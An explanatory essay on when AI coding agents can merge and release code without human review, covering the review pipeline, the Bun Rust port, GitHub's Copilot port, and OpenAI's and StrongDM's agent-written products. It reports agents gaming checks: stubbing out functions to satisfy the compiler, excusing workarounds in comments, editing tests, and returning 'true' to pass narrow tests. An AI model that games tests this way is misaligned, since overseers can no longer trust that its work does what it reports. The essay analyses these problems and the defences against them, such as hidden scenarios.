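# Software engineering as the domain where AI agents come closest to the conditions for full automation

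## What full automation has required, and how a code change reaches users

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Much of it consists of small changes to existing programs, such as fixing a fault, adding a feature or replacing an outdated component. Coding agents now do a good part of this work. These are AI systems that plan a code change, edit files, run commands and tests, and submit the result. Many companies ask a second person to read each change before it reaches users. Agents have made this practice harder to keep up, because they can often write a change faster than a person can read it.

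Organisations already let software make vast numbers of decisions that nobody reviews individually. These decisions tend to share three features: mistakes show up quickly, mistakes can be reversed, and each decision is bounded, meaning that it is small and separate from the others. Software engineering comes closer to these conditions than most work given to AI agents, but it meets them unevenly. The hard cases are those where a condition seems to hold but doesn't.

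### Why the conditions make review less valuable

Reviewing a decision is worth about p × c × L, where p is the chance that the decision is wrong after any automatic checks, c is the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake, and L is the loss if nobody does. The review is worthwhile if that figure exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Suppose one decision in fifty is wrong and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. If a mistake costs $500, each review saves $5 on average, which pays for very little of an engineer's time. The average saving rises to $50,000 if a mistake costs $5 million.

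Fast feedback lowers p, because automatic checks remove many mistakes before a reviewer would see them. It also lowers L, because mistakes that slip through do harm for a shorter time. Reversibility lowers L too, by limiting the loss to the harm done before the mistake is undone, plus the cost of undoing it. Bounded decisions cap L and let people supervise in bulk, by watching the error rate over thousands of similar decisions and adjusting the system when the rate climbs. All of this assumes that the mistakes are independent. A thousand small decisions with the same flaw amount to one large decision, so calculating the risk of any single one badly understates the stakes.

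Card-fraud screening is a familiar example. When somebody pays by card, the bank's software scores the purchase for fraud risk, then approves it, declines it or asks the cardholder to confirm. No employee could review each purchase in the time available. A customer at the till notices a wrongful refusal almost at once, and a text message or a second attempt usually fixes it. Missed fraud may go unnoticed until the cardholder reads a monthly statement, so feedback on it is weaker, but the bank can refund the money and each decision concerns only one purchase. Bank staff handle disputed cases and decide where to set the thresholds.

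### Where the conditions come from

The list of three is a synthesis of several works. None of them contains the full list, and they were mostly written to answer other questions.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, argues that skilled intuition develops where the environment offers reliable cues and people get long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and nurses work in such environments, unlike people who pick individual stocks. Rapid feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. The paper describes an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. The equivalent in software is a set of tests that accepts the wrong behavior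 as correct.

In the same article, Kahneman and Klein say that replacing human judgement with an algorithm requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. The body of similar cases is the closest they come to requiring bounded decisions. Their example is personal loans, where algorithms had largely replaced loan officers and, in their view, produced better results. They still wanted people to monitor the algorithms, but warned that this is difficult because operators become less vigilant once a machine makes the decisions.

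Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. These include clear feedback with definable goals and tolerance for error, which is close to reversibility but not the same, since an organisation may tolerate errors that it cannot undo. The list was about which tasks a machine could learn, and part of it has dated. It ruled out tasks that need long chains of reasoning and diverse background knowledge, but coding agents now do such tasks routinely. The criteria about feedback and error have lasted better, probably because they depend more on the task than on the machine.

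In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Verification works best when people agree on what a good solution is, when a check takes seconds, when many checks can run at once, when the check tracks real quality closely, and when it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Code with good tests does well on most of these criteria. But Wei says that for some data-processing programs, following another person's code takes as long as writing new code. So code is easy to check only when somebody has already written tests with wide coverage; otherwise, the checker has to read it.

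### One small change, from branch to production

Suppose an online shop rounds its discounted prices too early. A customer buys three notebooks at $1.25 each, with 10% off. The shop's code discounts each notebook to $1.125, rounds that up to $1.13, and charges $3.39. Under its terms, the shop should round only the total and charge $3.38. An engineer or a coding agent sets out to fix the code.

The code is kept in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every earlier state of the files along with who changed them and when. To make a change, the author first creates a branch, a separate line of work that starts as a copy of the main version. Customers don't use the branch, so mistakes there don't affect them, and the author can undo a change by restoring an earlier state from the history.

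Then the author writes a test, a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the correct answer. This one puts three discounted notebooks in a basket and checks that the total is $3.38. It fails on the old code and passes on the new. The author also runs the rest of the test suite, the full collection of tests, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else that uses the same calculation, such as refunds. This feedback is fast, taking seconds for one test and often minutes for the suite.

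The author now opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main version of the program. It shows the lines removed and added, with a short explanation. In terms of the three conditions, a pull request bounds the decision, since there is one definite thing to accept or refuse. But it doesn't limit the size of the change. The rounding fix might take four lines, and an agent can just as easily submit ten thousand.

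Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a service that runs tests and other checks on every proposed change. It uses a clean machine so that a quirk of the author's computer cannot hide a fault. CI is another form of fast feedback, and some companies spend heavily on it. *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter on how Google edits its own code in bulk, reports that Google's CI runs every test that depends on the changed files, even indirectly, which Wright concedes is probably overkill.

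A colleague then reviews the pull request, which can take hours or days. Review compensates for weaknesses in the three conditions but doesn't directly support any of them. For instance, a reviewer might remember that the program rounds invoices for business customers separately, in code that no test covers.

If the reviewer approves, somebody merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the main version of the code. With auto-merge, the pull request merges automatically once specified checks pass. A merge is unreviewed if no human has examined the changes other than the author or the person who prompted the agent. Auto-merge and unreviewed merging often go together, but a team can also use auto-merge on pull requests that a person has already approved. Merging one small pull request at a time makes changes easier to undo, because version control records each one as a unit that someone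 can later remove.

The merged code must then reach production, the live system that users and their data depend on. Cautious companies release it in stages. Instagram's engineers described sending each release first to a "canary", a small group of machines used to catch problems early, and then to the rest. If more than 1% of machines failed to take the new version, they counted the release as a failure. InfoQ (2014) reported that the online marketplace Etsy ran new code in a near-exact copy of production, open only to employees, before customers saw it. Etsy's engineers also used config flags, switches that turn a feature on or off without a new release. These measures bound the decision by reducing its blast radius, meaning how much of the system and how many users a faulty change can affect. If the shop shows its new price calculation to 1% of customers, a wrong price reaches only those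 customers.

Once the code is live, engineers get fast feedback by monitoring error counts, loading times, sales and other measures for sudden changes. Etsy's *Tracking Every Release* explains that the company lines up these graphs with its release times because ordinary monitoring shows the effects of a change, and the engineers wanted to find the cause. Monitoring works for faults that noticeably change one of these measures. A crash at checkout would be obvious in minutes, but the original one-cent overcharge could go unnoticed for years.

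If something goes wrong, the team can revert the change by merging a new change that undoes it in the code, or do a rollback by putting an earlier version of the program back into production. A rollback is usually quicker, and a revert keeps the fault from returning with the next release. Both make the code change reversible but not its effects, so if the new calculation had overcharged people, somebody would still have to send refunds.

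### What reviewers do besides finding faults

How much a company loses by dropping review depends on what its reviewers were doing. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied reviews at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 people across 16 product teams, sorting 570 review comments by subject, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Respondents most often gave finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors. Only five comments concerned security. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code were twice as common as comments on defects.

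The 14% counts comments without weighing their importance, and one comment that prevents a data leak matters more than fifty about variable names. It also comes from a single company at a time when people wrote the code. Still, Bacchelli and Bird's interviews are consistent with it. Reviewers said that understanding the change was the hardest part, and survey respondents thought that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Reviewers who did not know the files tended to focus on formatting and obvious errors. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that teams that rely on review for quality assurance are taking a risk.

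Finding faults is also the purpose of review that tests can most clearly take over, because they run the same way every time. But a test covers only what someone thought to check. One senior tester at Microsoft said that review was sometimes a cheaper way to find bugs than testing, which is plausible for faults that nobody foresaw. The test for the notebooks expects $3.38 because its author believed that was correct. If the author misread the terms, the code and the test are both wrong, and CI still passes.

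Passing tests doesn't show that code is well designed. Two versions of the price calculation can pass the same tests even if one keeps the rounding rule in one place and the other copies it into six. At Microsoft, 17% of programmers said they reviewed code mainly to find alternative solutions, a reason managers hardly mentioned.

Review also spreads knowledge, a benefit that all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up without prompting. A programmer who has read the pull request knows that the rounding rule exists and where to find it, which matters when the author is on holiday or has left. If an agent writes the change and nobody reads it, possibly nobody on the team knows about the rule.

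Finally, review assigns responsibility. The Microsoft managers wanted to be sure that no one could change the code in secret, and both programmers and managers valued having more than one person who knew each part of it. Google keeps files that list who may approve changes to each part of the code. Passing tests are evidence that a change works, but an approval also records a second person, besides the author, who can be contacted if something goes wrong.

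Reading every pull request is only one way to get these other benefits. A team can also get them by agreeing on a design before anyone writes code, or by naming an owner for a whole service. Several companies had started to shift human judgement in this way long before they had coding agents.

### Merging and releasing unread changes before AI agents

The most basic example is the dependency update. Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain and regularly update. Dependabot, which belongs to GitHub, and Renovate, an open-source tool, look for new versions and open pull requests to adopt them. Teams can set these to auto-merge when CI passes. In Renovate, auto-merge is off by default, and teams commonly allow it for minor versions, which should not change existing behaviour, while a person reviews major ones. The pull request may change only a single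 line but can bring in thousands of lines written by strangers, so the decision to merge is less bounded than it looks.

Google's bulk edits are the best-documented precedent. Wright describes "large-scale changes", such as replacing an outdated function in hundreds of thousands of places. A tool called Rosie splits the edit into small pieces along project boundaries, then tests each piece and sends it for review separately. Google requires review of every change, including these, but the local owners trusted the specialists who generated the edits and gave the edits only a cursory look. (Some companies have since argued that mandatory review in general was already a formality.) Google responded by sending most of the pieces to one "global approver", an expert in that kind of edit, whose software automatically approves every piece that matches the expected pattern, so the expert reads only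 the anomalies. Rosie handles thousands of changes a day this way.

The limits on this are strict. The author first writes a short proposal, and about a dozen people who oversee the process discuss it. They have turned down edits that they thought dangerous. Each piece has to work independently of the others and pass every test that it might affect. Rosie also caps the number of pieces waiting at one time. Most of the edits barely alter what the programs do. Google has loosened the testing requirement in one way. Its tools now ignore tests that have recently been "flaky", passing and failing at random, because the machine-made edits proved more trustworthy than those tests. Wright accepts that this could occasionally let a real fault through.

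Google's method works for agents when their task is repetitive, but much less well when they are building something new. When Google splits one edit into a thousand pieces, they all apply a single idea that an expert has examined. A thousand pull requests from a coding agent may contain a thousand different ideas, so Google's experience does not prove that agents' work can go unread.

Other companies automated the later part of the route, from merged code to users. An early example was IMVU, an online chat service with 3D avatars. The software-testing site DevelopSense (2009) quoted IMVU engineer Timothy Fitz as saying that all the tests ran every time someone submitted code, and that the code went live if they passed. The tests took nine minutes spread over 30 to 40 machines, the release took another six, and IMVU released new code about fifty times a day. Eric Ries, one of the company's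 founders, put the total at roughly 20 minutes in *An argument for continuous deployment* (2024), a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP. Most of that time was spent checking that the change would not harm the business, for example if a prankster submitted an infinite loop to the front page on April Fool's Day.

Both accounts come from insiders who were proud of the system, but Fitz acknowledged its limits. In a comment that DevelopSense also published, Fitz replied to a critic who had complained about the quality of IMVU's product. Fitz said that continuous deployment prevents regressions, in which old faults return or working features break, but does not by itself make the software good.

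Etsy's automation stopped earlier than that of the companies it is sometimes grouped with. In AVC's *Continuous Deployment* (2011), an investor describes being invited to release some code while at Etsy for a board meeting. The investor picked a change from a queue of reviewed and approved changes and pressed a button. Etsy was releasing code this way about 25 times a day. Etsy's *Quantum of Deployment* reports that a new tool cut the labour for a release from three developers and an operations engineer for over an hour, with everyone else on standby, to one person for under two minutes. According to Increment's *Ask an expert*, Etsy later grouped engineers into "trains" for each release, with at most eight in a train. The cap presumably makes it easier to work out whose change caused a problem.

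At Instagram the last human step disappeared almost by accident. The release script required an engineer to confirm the suggested version, then the canary, then the full release. Engineers always said yes when things were normal, so they set the script to proceed without confirmation. At first they did this only while they were at their desks to watch, but after a while they stopped watching. The rules for stopping a release stayed in place. This is a sensible way to build trust in an automatic process, although a record of routine successes is weak evidence of how the process will handle a rare failure.

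### Where AI agents went first

This machinery helps explain why AI agents found their first large market in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls on the public API, the interface through which outside developers use the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or running a command. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percentage points at most.

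The figure overstates software's share of what people use agents for because it counts actions, and coding takes many small ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data also cover only one provider, and Claude itself classified them. The figure doesn't show that the three conditions caused the pattern. Software engineers built the first agents, and they built them for their own work. Another possible cause, based on Wei's argument, is that the tests that make code easy to check also make it easy to train a model to write code.

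About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, so most of this agent use seems to have fallen short of full automation. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. Within software, the risk varied considerably by step. Anthropic lists deploying fixes to live web applications among the groups of actions with higher average risk, at 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. In the shop example, this is the step where the new price calculation leaves the branch and is first used to charge customers.

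## Porting Bun to Rust with an existing test suite as judge

Porting a program means translating it into another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. Few large programming jobs come closer to meeting the three conditions, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used agents running Anthropic's Claude to port its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. Bun runs and builds JavaScript software, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a single pull request that added just over a million lines.

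Most public information about the port comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner had reasons to present the project favorably, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. But he is open about the project's mistakes, and outsiders have since confirmed parts of his account.

Sumner wanted to get rid of Bun's recurring memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release unused memory themselves, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because it had released some too early. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes these bugs. Sumner thinks porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and that they would never have done it.

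### How the agents divided the work

Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided that the Rust would follow the Zig as literally as possible, even where this made the Rust clumsy. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded in a second document how long each piece of memory had to stay valid, which Rust programmers often have to spell out and Zig programmers don't. Sumner read over both documents.

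The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 files. According to Anthropic's guide to large code migrations (2026), one agent translated the files by following the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences between the two versions into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that the agents would otherwise have repeated throughout the program.

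For the main run, Sumner used about 64 agents across four working copies of the code. One agent translated a file, two looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them noticed that the new code released memory while a library was still using it, a fault the compiler had accepted. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

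The first attempt at this had gone wrong within two minutes because agents sharing a working copy ran Git commands that hid or wiped out each other's changes. Sumner then had Claude add a rule to the instructions banning those commands.

### How failures became the next tasks

None of the translated code worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which a script sorted by file and divided among the agents. Some agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner noticed that agents were also writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The shortcuts stopped within hours. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts this phase at about 12 hours, mostly while the team slept.

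Then the agents turned to the test suite, which on Linux has more than 60,000 tests and makes nearly 1.4 million checks. They ran about 100 test files at a time, and each failure went to an agent with the error message. Once the code reached CI, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The code passed the full suite on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows took longer.

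Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for patterns. When something kept going wrong, he changed the instructions that produced it and left the agents to fix individual faults. After every test passed on every platform, he checked that the tests were actually running, tried some commands on his own machine, and merged the code.

He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that does not rule out edits. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the port's history, lists three merges of agents' repairs to flaky tests. The repairs may well have been harmless, but tests are a less independent check on agents that can change them.

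Sumner says he read "a lot" of the new code side by side with the Zig, though he gives no figure, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 1,000 hours, and the whole project lasted 264, so he must have left most of the code unread. He had prompted the agents himself and mentions no other human reader, so as far as his account shows, the code was merged without independent human review.

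### Why the old program can judge the new one

In a port, the correct result is whatever the old program does, whereas with most code changes somebody has to decide what is correct. Bun's tests were unusually easy to reuse because they were written in TypeScript, not Zig, and so could run on either version. They also predate the port, so they could not have been affected by any misunderstanding on the part of the agents that translated the code.

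A team without such tests can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, did this when porting a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions, and agents worked on the differences until none remained. The developers of the Ladybird web browser set a stricter standard for a port of about 25,000 lines, requiring the old and new code to produce "byte-for-byte identical output" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

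The comparison itself can be faulty, so Anthropic advises running it on a deliberately broken copy of the program to check that the comparison fails. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code tool that inserts such defects automatically.

Even a sound test can miss a lot. Suppose the online shop ports its price calculation from Python to Rust. The existing test checks that the three discounted notebooks cost $3.38. The exact total is 337.5 cents. Python's standard rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number and Rust's rounds them away from zero, but both give 338, so the test passes. But a single notebook costs 112.5 cents, which the old program rounds to $1.12 and the new one to $1.13.

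Running both versions on last month's orders would expose the difference at the first order for one notebook. But it would not reveal that a new version took two seconds instead of two milliseconds, or that it never released memory and crashed the server after a week, unless someone also measured time and memory.

Using the old program as the standard also means copying its mistakes. If the Python version rounded discounts too early, a perfect port would do the same. Occasionally an improvement fails an old test. One of Bun's tests checked that a file with 25,000 levels of nesting produced an error instead of a crash. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

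### What went wrong after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a statement that stops a program if something that should be true isn't. In Bun's Zig code, whatever is inside an assertion always runs. The agents translated this one into a kind of Rust assertion that is left out of released builds. But the code inside it also registered a file so that a developer's browser would update after an edit, so the feature worked in debugging builds and sometimes broke in released ones.

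Another regression came from an agent's placeholder, which set the size of a storage block to 64 where the Zig version used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test exceeded the new limit, but some real projects did, and Bun crashed. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only those somebody had found, and the stable release was still six weeks away. By comparison, Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust version. Not all of the improvement came from the translation, since the team also improved its tools for finding leaks.

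The new version had meanwhile reached many users through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun and switched to the Rust version in June. Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it was using the port. The company Prisma, which had experienced memory leaks and lost database connections with the Zig version, tested the Rust version against the same failures and put it into production.

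The stable release, Bun 1.4, came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In between, the team put the code through 11 rounds of security review by Claude and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Agents propose fixes for these faults, and humans review the fixes.

### Criticism and replies

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, directed part of his criticism at Sumner himself. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley recalled Sumner as a newcomer who moved fast and took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) replied that Sumner had followed a serious procedure, with a written guide, a trial run and repeated review, and had never claimed that one prompt would be enough. The procedure is better evidence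 about the port than Sumner's early reputation.

A commenter on a forum for Zig programmers, in a thread also titled *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the AI bill, which Sumner put at about $165,000, left out the work of making the code read the way Rust programmers normally write it. A traditional rewrite would have included that work. Sumner had planned for this, and says that the literal translation lets anyone who knew the old code understand the new, which is a real benefit when nobody has read the whole thing. But the commenter is right that the bill was not the full cost. About 4% of the Rust was still in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler cannot give its usual guarantees about memory.

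In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, complained about repeatedly missed release dates. Shortly before 1.4 came out, the project had over 5,000 open pull requests, and in the previous month bots had made about 17,000 commits (saved changes), compared with Sumner's 790. The release did arrive within days, and *Bun 1.4* (2026), by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, reports that it fixed over 2,900 issues. But the backlog suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could decide on them, a problem the port itself did not have.

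### GitHub's port in 128 pieces

GitHub took the gradual route that Sumner had rejected. It ported the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work with a team behind him. Toub estimated that the port took about $120,000 in AI costs and three weeks of his own time.

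The team replaced one component per pull request, directly in the main version, and meanwhile shipped 135 releases. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests and says that the process included human review. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, however, that no human read all 800,000 lines.

GitHub's approach meets the third condition much better because GitHub could find and undo a faulty component separately. Bun's agents worked on bounded pieces, but the merge was a single, very large decision. Before the merge, Sumner could have deleted the branch and lost only time and money. Afterwards, users could stay on the last Zig version, but every change the team built on the Rust code would have made going back harder. GitHub's approach was not obviously slower either, since Bun took between 15 and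 16 weeks from the first day of the port to a stable release, although that release also contained a lot of other work.

### How far this carries to new features

Gergely thinks other teams can repeat Sumner's success if they have an engineer who knows the code deeply, have an extremely robust test suite, and are willing to spend a lot on AI. A team adding a new feature can have the engineer and the money, but it usually lacks the tests. Agents can write tests, and Anthropic recommends having them do so for ports that lack them. But a team porting a program can check the new tests by running them against the old version, while a team adding a new feature has no earlier version to check against.

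Some new features resemble ports because agents building them also have an outside standard to work towards. Bun aims to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than 1.3 did. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a tool that checks TypeScript code for type errors. The team ported it from an existing checker, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

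Version 1.4 also added Bun.WebView, which lets a program control a web browser. Similar tools exist, but somebody still has to choose which commands Bun should offer and what they should do when a page fails to load. That person may only recognise a bad choice after using it. A few companies have nonetheless had agents build whole products from scratch, while maintainers of existing projects often reject agents' code even when it passes every test.

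## How OpenAI and StrongDM built products whose code no human has to read

In late August 2025 a small team at OpenAI started a product from scratch and agreed that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write all of its code, including the tests and CI settings. Unlike Bun's agents, Codex had no older program to imitate, so somebody had to decide what the correct behaviour was.

Five months later the team had about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Lopopolo himself set the rule against hand-written code. Three engineers did most of the work, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI and some outside testers have used the product.

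Engineers may review pull requests but don't have to, and over time they handed nearly all review to other agents. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines each, so an engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to review everything their own agents produced.

### From a bug report to a merged fix

By February 2026 an engineer on the team could describe a bug in one prompt and get back a merged fix. Codex checks the state of the code, reproduces the bug in a running copy of the app and records a video of the failure. It writes a fix, tests it in the running app and records a second video. Then it opens a pull request, responds to comments from other agents and any from humans, and repairs the build if it breaks. If a question needs human judgement, Codex asks a person. Otherwise it merges the change itself. Some runs on a single task last more than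 six hours, often overnight.

The videos let a person check the result without reading the code, but they show only what Codex selects to record. If it were fixing the rounding fault in the online shop, it would record a basket totalling $3.39 before the fix and $3.38 after it. It would probably not record the refunds page, even though that page uses the same calculation and the fix might have broken it.

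In Latent Space's April 2026 interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. Whenever Codex got stuck, the engineers asked what it was missing, such as a tool or documentation, and had Codex create it.

### What took the reader's place

Much of what they built does jobs that a reviewer would otherwise do. Every area of the app, such as the settings, has the same six layers in a fixed order, from data definitions to the user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. A similar rule in the online shop might forbid the price calculation from depending on the checkout page, so that redesigning the page could not change what customers pay. Lopopolo says that companies usually put off this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers.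 It helps limit what each change can affect, which matters more when nobody is watching for side effects.

Codex also wrote linters, programs that scan code for broken rules, to enforce the layering, limits on file size, and conventions for names and logs. The linters' error messages tell the agent how to fix the problem. When something goes wrong, the engineers add to the written rules. Lopopolo describes an alert caused by a missing timeout, the limit on how long a program waits for an answer. An engineer would ask Codex to add the timeout and to change the documentation to require one for every network call. Without that rule, a human reviewer might have to point out the same fault again.

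Each change gets its own running copy of the app, with separate logs and performance measurements, and this copy is deleted when the task is over. Codex can therefore work toward targets such as a startup time under 800 milliseconds and catch slowdowns that checking the app's output would miss. The team also keeps build time under a minute so that agents get feedback quickly.

Other agents review the pull request. At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment, and some changes went back and forth without settling. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and let the writing agent postpone or reject their suggestions. This ended the deadlock, though it presumably let some faults through.

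The last job was cleaning up after Codex, which copies the patterns it finds in existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. So they wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now regularly search the code for violations and open small pull requests to correct them. An engineer can review most of these in under a minute before they merge automatically. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the engineer gives a thumbs up or down, and the agents use that feedback in their next search.

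Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that nearly all of this is about keeping the code orderly and easy to maintain. She finds no verification in Lopopolo's article that the product does what it should. A price calculation, for example, can sit in the right layer, have a sensible name and still overcharge people. She is mostly right. Codex does check behaviour by operating the app to test its fixes, but it also decides what to test and whether the result is correct. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code, since it sells the agent that wrote this product.

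### When corrections are cheap

The team lets few checks block a merge. If a test fails at random, the engineers often let the change through and deal with the failure in a later run. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". An agent can write a correction while the engineers do other work, but a pull request that waits for a reader goes out of date as other agents change the same files. Reading it also takes the engineers' attention, which is the one thing the team can't buy more of. Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code.

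For this product the argument is fairly convincing, partly because merging a change doesn't release it. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a person still decides when to prepare a release, and that a person must approve a smoke test, a brief trial of the main functions, before the app goes out to users. His article didn't mention this. The trial may catch faults that the agents miss, and any that remain reach mostly OpenAI employees, who can complain to the people responsible. The product is also a desktop app, so it doesn't have to be as reliable as a service that other systems depend on.

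Most human review now happens after the merge. Lopopolo compares himself to a technical lead with 500 engineers, who reads a sample of their code to find out where they are struggling. Sampling works well for finding mistakes that agents make every day but can easily miss one they make only once, so it suits a product where no single mistake can do much damage.

Correcting a faulty change doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If the change sends one customer's files to another, an agent may fix the code in ten minutes, but the wrong customer still has the files. The Fridays the team spent on corrections are also evidence that fixing mistakes wasn't always easy, even in a beta. A poor pattern merged on Monday could be in many more files by the end of the week because agents had copied it, which contradicts the assumption that small mistakes stay separate. Corrections became easy again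 only after the engineers found a way to automate them.

Code review normally also keeps teammates informed about changes, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. Without it, the team's seven engineers met for 45 minutes every day to keep everyone up to date on the state of the code, which took more than five hours of combined working time a day. Even so, a teammate once replaced the tool Codex used to control the app while Lopopolo was using that tool, and he only discovered it later. He told Tessl that he found this shocking.

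Lopopolo warns that the agent's ability to take a bug all the way to a merged fix depends on this repository's structure and tools, and "should not be assumed to generalize without similar investment". He also says the team doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over several years. Most other companies would have a harder time because they have old code. Böckeler compares adding such rules to an existing program to running an automatic checker on code that has never had one and being overwhelmed by alerts.

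### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

OpenAI made human code review optional, but StrongDM's AI team forbids it in its published rules. StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a customer's databases, servers and other systems. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, set up the three-person team, which decided in its first hour to write no code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) calls the result a "Software Factory", in which people write specifications and test scenarios, and agents produce code until it meets them. He also advises spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

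The team found early on that tests were necessary but not enough. Its agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test and does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests has another way out, since it can rewrite a test to agree with faulty code. (Agents' cheating on tests is also a problem for people who maintain open-source software.)

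Suppose the online shop asks an agent to fix its discounts, and the only test uses the basket of three notebooks. The agent could write code that returns $3.38 for every basket. The test would pass, and nobody would notice the error until a customer bought something else.

StrongDM responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end, and often storing them outside the code, where the agents cannot see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of training so they can later test whether a model has learned something general or memorised the answers. In the shop, a hidden scenario might have a customer buy three notebooks and a pen with a discount, return one notebook and expect a refund of what they paid for it. An agent that can't see this scenario can't write a special case for it, so its best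 chance of passing is to write a calculation that works for any basket.

Testing against hidden scenarios is an improvement on letting agents mark their own work, and I think it is the most useful idea in either company's account. But the scenarios become less reliable with reuse. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a process in which agents continue until the scenarios pass and keep passing. Every failed attempt reveals a little about what the scenarios contain, and after enough attempts the code may fit them without working more generally. Machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by keeping a further set of data that they use only once, at the end.

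Hidden scenarios also can't test for something nobody thought of. StrongDM explains on its company blog that people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. If they forget to include an employee who moves from finance to sales and should lose access to the payroll, the agents' software will never be tested on that case. People now use the judgement they once applied to reading code to choose scenarios.

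### Copies of Okta and Slack

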